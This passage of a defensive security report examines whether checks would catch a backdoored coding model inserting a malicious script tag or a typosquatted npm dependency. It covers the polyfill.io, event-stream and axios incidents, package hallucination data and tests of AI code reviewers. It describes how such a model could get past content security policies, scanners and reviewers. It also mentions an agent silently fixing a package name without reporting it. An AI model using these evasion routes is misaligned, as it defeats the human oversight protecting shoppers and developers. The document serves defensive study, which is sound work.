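<script src="https://cdn.shop-stats.example/v2/stats.js"></script>
```

Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's pages, but a script loaded by a line like this runs as part of the page that loaded it. It can read what the customer types, including a card number, and send it to another server. It can also change the page or redirect the customer. If the card fields sit in a separate frame run by a payment company, the script can't read them directly, but it can cover the frame with a fake form.

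The server can send a different file each time, so a reviewer who downloads the script may get a harmless visitor counter, while customers get something else a month later.

Outside scripts are also very common. According to the *Third Parties* chapter of the Web Almanac, a yearly survey of millions of web pages, at least 90% of pages in 2025 loaded something from another company's site. The median desktop page made 83 such requests, and scripts were among the most common types. Most of these outside files also loaded content from at least one more company, so a site's own code doesn't list everything that runs on its pages.

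### The polyfill.io compromise

In 2024 a trusted script address became malicious without any change to the code of the sites that used it. Polyfill is an open-source project that helps old browsers display newer websites, and many sites loaded it from cdn.polyfill.io. In February 2024 the Chinese company Funnull acquired the domain and the project's GitHub account. On June 25, the e-commerce security company Sansec reported that the domain was sending malware to phone users (*Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites*, 2024).

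More than 100,000 sites loaded the file, including those of JSTOR, Intuit and the World Economic Forum. The UAE Cyber Security Council put the number of potentially affected sites at over 380,000. Neither number measures how many visitors received the malware.

The server built the file for each request using information the visitor's browser sent. The version Sansec decoded redirected people to a sports betting site, but only on certain phones and at certain hours. It did nothing when it detected a site administrator, and it waited before acting if the page used a web analytics service. According to the published code, phone users who had not just come from another website usually had a 10% to 20% chance of being selected for redirection, depending on the hour. A developer who opened the site once on a laptop would have seen nothing wrong.

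No automated check is known to have caught the problem before people noticed it. After the sale, the service's creator, Andrew Betts, urged users to remove it, according to *More than 100K sites impacted by Polyfill supply chain attack*. SecurityWeek reported that website owners then saw abnormal behavior and complained, and that Sansec and another security company, C/side, confirmed the malware. Somebody quickly removed the complaints posted on the project's GitHub page. Two days after Sansec's report, the internet company Cloudflare was replacing the file with a safe version, and the registrar had suspended the domain.

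About four months passed between the sale and the confirmation, although the malware may have started some time after the sale. The site owners had chosen this address themselves, when it was trustworthy. The case therefore shows that a script can change after review, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer would question a new address.

### Scanner rules for outside scripts

Several scanners warn about external scripts that lack an integrity attribute, a stored fingerprint of the expected file. GitLab's *Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere* describes one such check and rates the risk as low. ZAP, a free scanner that examines running websites, rates it as medium. SonarJS, a set of rules for JavaScript code, has a similar rule in its recommended configuration. The GitLab and ZAP checks should flag the added line if the team runs them.

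However, these rules would flag the added script only because it lacks a fingerprint, and most legitimate outside scripts lack one too. The Web Almanac's *Security* chapter found that 25.9% of desktop pages and 23.6% of mobile pages used fingerprints in 2025. On the remaining pages, these rules would flag every outside script. A shop with ten legitimate outside scripts and no fingerprints would go from ten warnings to eleven, and nothing would distinguish the malicious script from the others. The added line would be more noticeable if the scanner reported only new findings.

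Following the scanner's advice may not help either. ZAP calculates a fingerprint for the script and includes it in the alert, so a developer can copy it into the tag. This protects customers if the server is still sending a harmless file, because their browsers will refuse a later replacement. But if the file is already malicious, the fingerprint will match it, so browsers will still run it and the warning will disappear.

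CodeQL's rules are narrower. The rule described in GitHub's *Inclusion of functionality from an untrusted source* flags outside scripts loaded over an unencrypted connection, and scripts from a set list of hosts if they lack a fingerprint. GitHub's *JavaScript and TypeScript queries for CodeQL analysis* lists a second rule, for untrusted domains, and GitHub's *Module FunctionalityFromUntrustedSource* shows that it uses a list of domains already identified as untrusted.

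These lists should keep false alarms low, and GitHub rates the first rule's precision as high. But the added line would apparently pass both rules, since it uses an encrypted connection and a new address would be on neither list. Encryption only ensures that the file came from the server named in the tag, which here belongs to the attacker.

The list of untrusted domains is more useful once somebody has discovered an attack. If the list includes polyfill.io, for example, a team could find every page that still loads the file. The team can also extend the list of hosts that require fingerprints.

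The first rule is in CodeQL's default set, but according to GitHub's *Configuring default setup for code scanning*, someone with sufficient permissions must first turn scanning on. Scanning a company's private code also requires the GitHub Code Security product.

### Checking the file's fingerprint

Subresource integrity is a browser feature that checks a script file against its fingerprint, or hash. A developer calculates the hash and puts it in the script tag. According to *Subresource Integrity*, in MDN's web developer reference, the browser then calculates the hash of the file it receives and refuses to run the script if the hashes don't match.

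As with a model's checksum, a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the original file was trustworthy. A backdoored model could leave the fingerprint out of the script tag, in which case the browser makes no comparison, or it could include the correct fingerprint of the attacker's file.

Even then, the fingerprint would make review easier, because the attacker could no longer swap the file after approval. A reviewer could download the file, confirm its fingerprint and read the same code that customers would receive. But a tag can list several acceptable fingerprints, so the reviewer would have to check the file that matches each one. The script might also load other scripts, which its own fingerprint doesn't cover.

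Subresource integrity would have been difficult to use with polyfill.io, because the service sent different files to different browsers. GitHub notes that fingerprints are hard to use with services whose files change, although a developer can list one for each expected version. Any legitimate update to a fingerprinted file also stops the script from running until somebody updates the tag.

A newer browser setting, Integrity-Policy, can block every script that has no fingerprint, but the website has to turn it on. In *Intent to prototype and ship*, Kilic (2025) announced plans to add it to Firefox and wrote that Chrome already supported it. The setting would block the added line as written, but it would also block every legitimate script without a fingerprint, which would break important features on many sites.

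In *Integrity Policy monitoring and enforcing the use of SRI*, Helme therefore recommends starting in report-only mode, where the browser still runs scripts without a fingerprint but reports them to the site's owner. The shop would then receive a report about the added script and every other script without a fingerprint. A malicious tag with a valid fingerprint would not be reported in this mode, nor would it be stopped when blocking is on.

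### Listing the permitted sources

A site's content security policy can include a list of addresses from which scripts may load, which the customer's browser enforces. The shop might permit its own server, its payment company and one statistics service. The browser would then refuse to load scripts from `cdn.shop-stats.example`, even though nobody had identified that address as malicious. Scripts from permitted addresses would still run, so there would be no false alarms until the shop adopted a new service.

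The browser also shows an error when it blocks a script. If the developer tests the checkout page under the same policy customers get, the error appears before the change reaches a reviewer.

Most sites don't use this protection, which is off by default. The Web Almanac found a content security policy on 21.9% of sites in 2025. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* found one on 20.8% of popular sites (170,057 of 819,002) in June 2026.

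Many of these policies serve other purposes, such as stopping other sites from displaying the page inside a frame. The six most common policies in the Web Almanac's data account for 59% of the total on desktop and 66% on mobile, and none of them lists permitted script addresses. Probably no more than about one site in ten has a policy that could block the added line, though this is a rough estimate.

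A checkout page may be better protected than average because, according to Report URI, the payment card industry's security standard requires companies to authorize scripts and detect changes to them. The company sells a service for meeting those requirements, so it has an interest in emphasizing them. It also found that 46.8% of policies allow code written directly into the page. This seriously weakens them against some other attacks, but it doesn't by itself let the browser load a script from a new address.

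A policy that controls scripts can use nonces or hashes instead of a list of addresses. Weichselbaum's *Mitigate cross-site scripting (XSS) with a strict Content Security Policy (CSP)* recommends them because attackers can get around most address lists. A nonce is a random number that the server generates for each page view and puts in both the policy and the permitted script tags. An outsider who slips a script into a page, such as through a customer review, can't guess the number.

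A coding model that edits the page's source can give its own script tag a valid nonce without guessing it, by copying the instruction that existing tags use to insert the current one. A nonce policy may therefore be stronger than an address list against the attacks Weichselbaum describes, but weaker against this one.

| Type of policy | The added line on its own | What to look for in the same change |
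|---|---|---|
| List of addresses | The browser blocks it, unless its address is already permitted | A new or broader entry on the list |
| Nonces | The browser blocks it if the tag has no nonce | A nonce on the new tag, as on legitimate ones |
| Hashes | The browser blocks it | A new hash in the policy |

An address list fails most obviously when the change that adds the script also adds its address to the list, which a developer adding a legitimate service also has to do. An honest coding agent might also add the address to clear the browser's error. The shop can make this harder by keeping the policy where the coding model can't edit it and having somebody else approve new entries. It should also avoid broad entries, such as a public file-hosting service where anyone can upload a script.

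A list of permitted script addresses would have let the first polyfill.io script run, because any site using the service had to permit it. But the redirect in Sansec's sample depended on a second script, loaded from an address that imitated Google Analytics by replacing each "l" with an "i". A narrow list would probably have blocked that second script. The policy Weichselbaum recommends would probably have allowed it, because it lets trusted scripts load others. Sansec did not test either policy, and the attackers could have put all the code in the first file.

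### When somebody has to question the address

For the checkout page, the most useful automatic check is a list of approved script addresses. The shop can enforce the list in customers' browsers and write its own scanner rule that flags any other address in a pull request. The scanner rule works before the change goes live. Neither check requires knowing that the new address is malicious, and a shop that rarely adopts new services should see few false alarms.

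A standard installation of CodeQL would probably miss the line, and a rule about missing fingerprints would do little to distinguish it from legitimate scripts. The shop depends on a reviewer to question the address or, if it keeps an approved list, on somebody to question each new entry.

Keeping a copy of the script on the shop's own server can make the decision easier. The code then becomes part of the pull request, where people and scanners can examine it, and the outside company can't change it without another pull request. This won't work for services that must keep updating their own scripts. For those, the person approving the address could get it from the provider's official documentation instead of relying on the address the model supplied.

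## Would anything flag a substituted dependency?

A content security policy can block a script from a new address, but it doesn't help with a package, because the build system usually puts the package's code into the shop's own files. The shop has to catch a substituted dependency earlier. Suppose the checkout page needs a package that checks card numbers for typing errors. The real one has the made-up name `example-cardcheck`, and the coding model adds this line to the project's list of dependencies:

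```
"example-cardchek": "^2.1.0"
```

One letter is missing. If the package under the wrong name also checks card numbers correctly, the page works and the tests pass.

### How a name becomes running code

JavaScript projects usually get their packages through npm, a program that downloads them from a public registry of the same name. Python's main registry is PyPI. When a developer or an agent runs `npm install`, npm looks up each name on the project's list and downloads a release in the permitted range, which here means 2.1.0 or any later version below 3.0.0. It then does the same for the packages that each download needs. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the average package relies on 79 others in this way.

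npm can't tell whether a name is the one the developer meant. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, according to Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*.

After installing the packages, npm writes a lockfile listing exactly what it installed. The sample entry in Copes' *The package-lock.json guide* contains a version number, a download address and a hash of the file. npm's *package-lock.json* advises teams to store this file with their code so that everyone installs identical packages. A lockfile therefore protects the shop if a package changes later, but if the model chose the wrong package, the lockfile makes everyone install it.

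A package can also include install scripts, which are commands for npm to run during installation. For years npm ran them automatically with the user's full permissions, so a malicious script could steal passwords from a developer's machine before the program had used the package. Only about 2% of packages have such scripts, according to research that Guo and colleagues cite.

npm 12 runs a dependency's install scripts only if the project explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). It came out on July 8, 2026, as Gooding (2026) reports in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*. Older versions run these scripts by default, so teams that use those versions are still exposed unless they have turned the scripts off. Even with npm 12, a coding agent with the developer's permissions might be able to allow a script on its own.

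Blocking install scripts only delays the package's code, which still runs when the shop's software uses the package. By then it may be handling card numbers. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package that worked this way and had recorded millions of downloads.

### Names that belong to nobody

The substitution works only if somebody controls a package called `example-cardchek`. Otherwise npm can't find the package and the installation fails with an error. *PackMonitor* (2026) counts such build failures as a drawback of using coding agents, but here the failure is useful because a developer who reads the error may notice the misspelling. However, an agent might correct the name and continue without the developer ever learning of the misspelling.

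An attacker therefore has to publish the package before the backdoored model names it. Unlike weakening a setting, this leaves public evidence, including the publisher's account and the date the package first appeared.

Non-malicious models also get package names wrong. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and checked every package the code referred to. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages and open-source models invented 21.7%. Across all the models, 19.7% of the packages were invented, with 205,474 different names among them.

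Churilov repeated the test in April 2026 with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the names against the live registries that November. The models gave 199,840 answers, and each invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages it mentioned. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, invented 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared in this group. Churilov cautions that smaller open-weight models may still be as unreliable as those of 2024. An agent that looks up packages before naming them could invent fewer than any of these models did.

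Attackers can register package names that models invent, a tactic known as slopsquatting. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study (about 1%) within roughly six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the registrations may have come from researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

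### A mistake or a planted name

Because of these errors, a wrong name is only weak evidence that the model is backdoored. The five models invented at least one package in about 5% of their Python answers. If, as before, one model in a thousand is backdoored and always makes the substitution, an invented name in a Python program would raise the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to about 2%.

The package's age can be more informative than its name. If the wrong name led to a package registered in the past six months, the same calculation would give about 65%, because only 1% of the names invented by honest models led to such a package. This is an upper estimate, because honest models that search the web also recommend new packages. An attacker could avoid suspicion by registering the package a year in advance.

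An attacker could also choose a package name that honest models tend to invent. All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 names, so a team that found one of these in its code would have little reason to suspect the model of malice. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) shows that other people can deliberately induce a coding agent to invent names, so an outsider could also be responsible for the name.

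### What the reviewer gets to see

The project's dependency list shows a reviewer only the name `example-cardchek`. The lockfile contains more, including the address the package came from, but it is long, and one new package can add dozens of entries. Review pages may also collapse the lockfile because a program generates it, so a reviewer has to click to see the changes.

The lockfile also lists indirect dependencies. If a package the shop already uses adds a malicious dependency, the project's own dependency list may show only a new version number, or no change at all. A simple program could compare the old and new lockfiles and give the reviewer a short list of new packages, though it wouldn't determine whether they are safe.

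Another approach is to flag unusual changes automatically. *Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that does this using signals such as the size of a change, whether it touches sensitive files like the dependency list, and how much the author has contributed before, without analyzing what the code does. On 15 projects that had contained malware, the tool found 53% of the malicious changes, and in most projects it flagged less than 1% of all changes. It would probably do worse here, because a backdoored model's change arrives under the name of a trusted developer and adding a package is an ordinary part of building a new page.

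A program can also compare a new name with existing ones and warn about near matches. `example-cardchek` is one edit away from the real name, so this check should catch it. But npm has about 4.2 million packages and PyPI about 857,000, so many legitimate names also resemble other names. Of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, 54 were one edit away from a registered package. Allowing two edits raised this to 81, but Churilov considers that result nearly meaningless because so many names are within two edits of a registered one. Comparing new names only with popular packages would reduce false alarms.

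Similarity checks miss names that are misleading without being misspelled. In a major attack in March 2026, the malicious package was named plain-crypto-js, after the legitimate crypto-js. The two names are six edits apart, but plain-crypto-js looks like a simpler version of crypto-js.

Checking that the package exists isn't enough either. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names their detector flagged already belonged to packages on PyPI, mostly poor imitations of well-known projects, so an existence check would have accepted them. It would also accept a substituted dependency, because the attacker has made sure that the package exists.

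Any check on the name has to happen before a coding agent installs the package, which may be long before a pull request exists. According to *YUL* (2026), Bagmar and Saraf built a check that blocks Python install commands if the package is misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known to be vulnerable, and it stopped 10 of their 11 attack scenarios. Eleven scenarios are too few to establish a reliable detection rate. The check also covers only install commands, but agents often write dependencies directly into a project file.

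The agents in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) installed suspicious packages without comment but recognized the problem when asked. A security instruction combined with an automatic check before installation prevented most of the bad installs. A team that fears a backdoor should rely on the automatic check, because a backdoored model could ignore the instruction or answer the question falsely.

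### How long malicious packages stay available

The best-known case of a small change that added a harmful dependency is event-stream, an npm package with about two million downloads a week. In 2018 a new contributor made several useful improvements and gained the trust of the original author, who handed over the project, according to CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability*. That September the new owner released a version with one added dependency, flatmap-stream, which contained code to steal from users of a Bitcoin wallet.

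The flatmap-stream files on GitHub looked innocent, but the version on npm contained the malicious code. Even a careful reviewer who read the new dependency's public source could therefore have approved it. The discovery came after a developer investigated an unexplained warning in another tool. npm's security team received a report on November 26, and npm then removed the package, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*. By then people had downloaded flatmap-stream nearly eight million times in about two and a half months, according to Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream* (2018).

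The March 2026 attack ended much sooner. It targeted axios, a package for sending web requests that had 101 million downloads a week (Willison, 2026, *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*). An attacker took over a maintainer's account and published two malicious releases. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) compared one of them with the previous version and found that the source code was identical. The only meaningful change was a new line in the dependency list for plain-crypto-js, whose install script gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

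The first malicious release appeared at 00:21 UTC on March 31. The maintainer's timeline, which Solar Designer (2026) quotes in *Re*, puts the removal at 03:15, and Datadog puts it about 25 minutes later. People noticed the problem within about an hour, but the attacker used the stolen account to delete their warnings.

Some malicious packages last much longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, October 2026) describes eight that attackers had been publishing since August 2023. The difference from axios is probably that millions of people use axios and security companies watch it closely, while few people have a reason to look at an obscure package.

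The data company Databricks studied about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026, and its findings support this explanation. According to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*, hijacked versions of legitimate packages made up 7% of the total but more than 99% of the recorded downloads. A substituted dependency would normally belong to the other 93%, which attackers create themselves and hardly anyone downloads. This obscurity is less of a drawback for an attacker with a backdoored model, because the model adds the package to its users' code.

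Tools like `npm audit` rely on advisory databases, so they can flag only packages that somebody has already reported. They should cause few false alarms, but they could not have flagged flatmap-stream before November 2018. Reporting can also be incomplete. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) found that advisories did not cover all eight packages in the long-running group.

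Checking after installation may also be too late. The plain-crypto-js package deleted the evidence of its install script, and according to UNU's *When trust becomes a weapon*, neither `npm audit` nor inspecting the installed files would reveal that the script had run.

### Scanning the package itself

Unlike ordinary static analysis, which looks for mistakes, some scanners check a package for suspicious behavior, such as collecting passwords and sending them to an outside server. They don't depend on anyone having reported the malware. Guo and colleagues tested 11 of them on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 of the most popular legitimate packages on npm. The table shows five of the tools, with false alarm rates calculated from the study's published results.

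| Scanner | How it decides | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 94% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | Fixed rules and data tracing | 90% | 2.5% |
| GENIE | Data tracing with strict conditions | 46% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI, rebuilt by the researchers | A language model judges the code alone | 44% | 0.7% |
| Packj, without running the package | Flags any sensitive operation | 99% | 86% |

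Guo and colleagues attribute the tools' differing results to the gap between what code can do and what it is meant to do. Legitimate and malicious packages both run commands and contact servers. Packj flags nearly every package that can do these things, while GENIE flags only packages with a specific combination of behaviors and misses over half of the malware.

The best results here are far better than those of ordinary vulnerability scanners, but they probably overstate how well the tools would detect a substituted dependency. The test used only malicious packages that someone had already discovered. The experts who confirmed them looked mainly at code that GuardDog and another tested scanner had flagged, which may favor those two tools. IntelGuard draws on more than 8,000 reports about known threats, and some of those reports may describe packages in the test.

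The malware was also unsophisticated. Guo and colleagues found no attempt at evasion in 80% of the malicious versions, nearly all from before 2026, whereas Databricks found signs of concealment in 72% of its more recent packages. The studies may define concealment differently, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on whether the detection rates hold for new attacks. Scanners trained on old malware can become outdated quickly. One detected 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023.

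The category most relevant to the checkout page is code that interferes with web pages, including code that steals what customers type into forms. GuardDog caught 27% of the packages in this category and IntelGuard caught 62.5%. Guo and colleagues attribute the low rates to the tools' focus on code that runs on servers and developers' machines rather than in browsers.

Even a low false alarm rate causes a lot of work when almost every package is harmless. *MalGuard* (2025) reports a trial on all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks. Its scanner flagged 144, of which 113 were malicious. If those were the only malicious packages, a scanner with GuardDog's rates from the npm test would have found about 100 of them and raised about 1,600 false alarms on the same uploads, so only about 6% of its flags would have been correct. The real number of false alarms might be lower, since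 popular packages like those in Guo and colleagues' test tend to cause more of them.

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) cites false alarm rates of 15% to 30% for existing PyPI scanners, and more than 4,000 false alerts a week for analysts to inspect. Newer scanners can do much better. In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), a scanner checked 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and averaged about two and a half correct detections and two false alarms a day. The trial doesn't show how much malware the scanner missed, because nobody examined all the packages it passed.

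A company has an easier task than a registry because it needs to check only the packages it uses. The second trial in *One Detector Fits All* followed 1,596 packages at a large software company and produced only 1.24 false alarms a day with the scanner set to a 10% false alarm rate. The company could therefore handle the false alarms from a sensitive scanner, especially if it scanned only new packages and new versions.

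### Stopping a package nobody has reported

A scanner's warning helps only if it arrives before someone installs the package. Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome* reports that a scanner from the security company Socket flagged plain-crypto-js within six minutes of its publication. The attacker still published the malicious version of axios about 15 minutes later, and npm distributed it for about three hours.

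A package manager can ignore releases younger than a certain age, which gives scanners and other users time to find the problem. According to the blogger Robert, pnpm, an alternative to npm, has enforced a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026, while npm has offered a similar setting since February but leaves it off by default. A 24-hour wait would have kept out the malicious axios releases, because npm removed them long before 24 hours had passed.

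The same wait would have protected against flatmap-stream only for the first day. It would probably not stop `example-cardchek`, because an attacker who plans to release a backdoored model can publish the package months ahead. The shop could require a much longer wait for packages it has never used, but a patient attacker could wait that out too.

According to SANS, a security training organization, teams were also protected from the axios attack if their lockfiles held axios at an earlier version or their systems blocked install scripts. Neither precaution would reliably stop the shop's substitution, because the model adds a new package that the team would then lock, and its malicious code can run when the checkout page does rather than during installation.

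It is unclear how many attackers depend on install scripts. Guo and colleagues found malicious ones in 72% of their sample. Databricks found new or altered scripts in 78% of hijacked versions but only 4% of packages that attackers had created. The 4% figure may leave out packages that had a script from the start. If it is accurate, though, blocking scripts does little against attacker-created packages, the kind a backdoored model would probably name.

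Publication records can reveal a hijacked package before anyone has analyzed its code. The malicious axios releases had no matching release on GitHub, which Willison suggests as a warning sign, and the attacker had bypassed the project's usual automated publishing process. But a malicious version can also come through the approved channel. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a self-spreading program called ChainDrop got into more than 400 npm packages with two billion monthly installs in August 2026. It began by compromising one package's automated release process, according to the Russian-language report *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026). An attacker who creates a new package can also publish it with normal records.

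Some products now combine several of these checks. GitHub's npm firewall, from October 2026, can block a package download because of an advisory, missing evidence of the package's origin, an install script or the package's age, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026). An old package with evidence of its origin, no install script and no advisory might still get through.

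The most dependable way to stop `example-cardchek` is a list of approved packages. The shop can run its own small registry that holds only those packages and block its machines from downloading any others. Installing the misnamed package then fails, whatever it contains and however long it has existed. The list has to include indirect dependencies, or an approved package could bring in an unapproved one, as event-stream and axios both did. It also has to specify versions, since a new release of an approved package may be malicious.

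None of the studies described here tested such a list, so it's uncertain how much work it would add in practice. Honest coding agents often add packages, as Andročec's experiment showed, and someone would have to decide whether to approve each new one. A hurried developer might approve `example-cardchek` because the build had failed without it. The person deciding should therefore start from what the package has to do, find the right name in the documentation of a known project, and compare it with the name the model wrote. A high download count isn't enough, as indexed-btree shows. For something as small as checking card numbers for typing errors, the shop could instead keep the few lines of code in its own project, where reviewers and scanners can read them.

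## Can AI reviewers catch what people and scanners miss?

Somebody has to judge whether the checkout page needs the new script source and the new dependency, and who controls each one. An AI reviewer can attempt this on every pull request, but its answer may be wrong.

### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer starts with the lines a pull request adds and removes, and several current tools also let the model read other files in the project. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a system in which several agents examine the change and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different kind of problem. Another step checks their findings against the code to filter out false alarms, and the system posts the rest as comments. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a tool that also tests likely vulnerabilities in an isolated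 environment before reporting them.

An AI reviewer's instructions determine what it looks for. By default, Anthropic's reviewer concentrates on bugs that would break the software, but a team can add its own instructions, such as to report every new outside address. A team can also tell it what to skip. Anthropic lists lockfiles as a common candidate, but skipping them would hide the fullest record of newly added packages from the reviewer.

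Anthropic's reviewer comments on a pull request but doesn't approve or block it. GitHub's Copilot does the same by default, but since September 2026 administrators have been able to let its approval count toward the approvals a change needs, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). They can also limit which files it may approve.

The main advantage of an AI reviewer over a fixed rule is that a team can ask it whether each line serves the stated purpose of the change. In the earlier example, where a line sends a copy of each order to an outside server, a model that has read the change's description might point out that nobody asked for this. But it might instead assume that the server belongs to a delivery company.

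### The 2025 Copilot test

GitHub's Copilot did very poorly in an early test of AI code review. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, submitted deliberately vulnerable code to the preview version of Copilot's review feature. Across seven datasets with hundreds of documented vulnerabilities, Copilot made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style. It reviewed 1,011 of the 1,019 files in WebGoat, an application for teaching security, and commented only on a typo. For another application, it made no comments the first time and seven when asked again.

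Some of these pull requests contained an entire application, which is far more than a reviewer normally gets at once. But Copilot also missed an SQL injection in an example with nine files, four of which it reviewed. It skipped many configuration and build files because it didn't support their formats.

The 2025 result is a poor guide to the current product because GitHub has changed the tool a lot since then. In May 2025, GitHub's *Copilot Code Review now supports all languages in public preview* (2025) announced support for every programming language. GitHub (2025) reported that by that December, Copilot could gather context from the whole project and run CodeQL as part of a review. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) added reviews of very large pull requests and automatic reviews of pull requests written by bots.

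### Language models against rule-based scanners

In March 2026, Pellew and Raza published results for ten language models that could search files, read them and run commands. They tested the models on the same 26 Python applications as their rule-based scanners, the best of which, Semgrep, had found 17.5% of the vulnerabilities. All ten models found more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 49.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.1%, and Grok 3, the weakest, 19.7%. About 78% of Sonnet's reports were correct, compared with 20% of Semgrep's.

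The gap between the language models and the scanners was especially wide for flaws that can be found only by following data through a program. Pellew and Raza report detection rates of 95% for the models and 32% for the scanners on SQL injection. On flaws that let an attacker run system commands, the rates were 83% for the models and 24% for the scanners.

These applications are public teaching material, so the models may have seen them in training, possibly along with descriptions of their flaws. The instructions also affected the results. A separate tool running on GPT-5.4 examined only three to five types of threat in each application and found less than 8% of the vulnerabilities.

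Anthropic's *Claude Code Security* (February 2026) reports that a team using Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 open-source vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades. This is good evidence that a model can find flaws people overlook, but the count doesn't show what share of flaws the model misses or how often it raises false alarms.

OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, from March 2026, reported that false positives fell by more than 50% during testing. This is a relative improvement, so it could mean a fall from 80% to below 40% or from 2% to below 1%.

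### Tests on malicious pull requests

The studies above concern flaws that were accidental or made for teaching. In *PRWeaver* (August 2026), Wang, Cheng and Xie tested three reviewing tools on 208 deliberate attacks against ten open-source projects. They ran every attack to confirm that it worked and that the project's relevant tests still passed. A tool got credit only if it identified the harm and connected it to a change that helped cause it.

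| Tool | Model | Detection rate, attack in one pull request | Detection rate, attack mixed with legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42% | 29% |
| OpenCodeReview | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 46% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 58% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 69% |
| Copilot | GPT-5.4 mini | 64% | 54% |
| Copilot | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 51% |

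The right-hand column is closer to how a backdoored coding model would work, inserting malicious code along with the code the developer requested. Even in that column, Copilot did far better than in 2025. Its misses would matter more at a company that accepts Copilot's approval in place of a person's.

The AI reviewers' rates fall in a similar range to those of the warned reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiment (32% or 81%, depending on the flaw), but the flaws were too different to tell whether people or models are better at catching them.

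Detection fell much further when a tool reviewed many changes together. With Haiku 4.5, Claude Code caught 67% of the attacks when it reviewed each attack alone, but only 22% when 24 harmless changes were in the same context (the material the model considers at one time). It caught 60% when it reviewed the attack and the harmless pull requests one by one. The other two tools also did much worse with everything in one context. A team should therefore have an AI reviewer check each pull request as it arrives instead of checking a whole release at once.

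A model can also notice a dangerous change and still let it pass. In one case, an attack weakened a feature that remembers trusted browsers. The reviewer described the changes correctly but treated them as a deliberate compromise between security and convenience, and reported no problem. A reviewer could excuse the shop's weakened setting in the same way if the developer's description seemed to justify it.

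Wang and colleagues ran each case once and did not measure false alarms. They also used fairly small or older models, so tools that use newer models may do better.

### Blocking a change for the wrong reason

An AI reviewer can stop a malicious change without finding what is wrong with it. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, on 31 vulnerable pull requests. CodeRabbit raised a serious security objection to 24 of them, which the researchers counted as blocking them, but it identified the intended vulnerability in only 16. In one of the other cases, it warned about secrets appearing in the user's browser but missed a flaw that let users of one project open another project's data. A developer who fixed the reported problem could have merged the change with the more important flaw still in it.

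CodeRabbit had the most trouble when the problem was a missing check. It blocked 9 of 14 such changes but correctly explained only 3. It also explained none of the seven cases where the necessary evidence was outside the changed files. CodeQL did worse, identifying none of the intended vulnerabilities, although its rules applied to 21 of the 31 cases.

Chen and colleagues also built a reviewer, PRGuard, which proposes a possible vulnerability and then checks the code for evidence of it. They ran it with GPT-5.5 and with an open-weight DeepSeek model on 63 vulnerable changes and 50 safe ones.

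| Result | PRGuard with GPT-5.5 | PRGuard with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable changes blocked | 43 of 63 (68%) | 49 of 63 (78%) |
| Intended vulnerability identified | 54 of 63 (86%) | 52 of 63 (83%) |
| Safe changes blocked | 5 of 50 (10%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |

In 37 of the 63 cases, the change visibly removed a protection, and both versions identified all of them. Of the other 26, one version identified only 17 and the other only 15. This is fairly encouraging for the weakened setting, because switching off an existing identity check also visibly removes a protection. But PRGuard's results were not very stable. When the researchers repeated some of the reviews, up to a quarter of the decisions changed.

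False alarms are also a problem when AI reviewers judge whether code works. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six language models wrongly rejected 10.6% of correct programs. When the instructions also asked for explanations and fixes, the rate rose to 16.0%, while the share of incorrect programs they accepted stayed at about 1%. This was not a test of security review, but the result suggests that asking a reviewer to write more can make it object more often. A team that wants explanations could ask for them only after the model has decided.

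### Finding a weakness and recognizing malice

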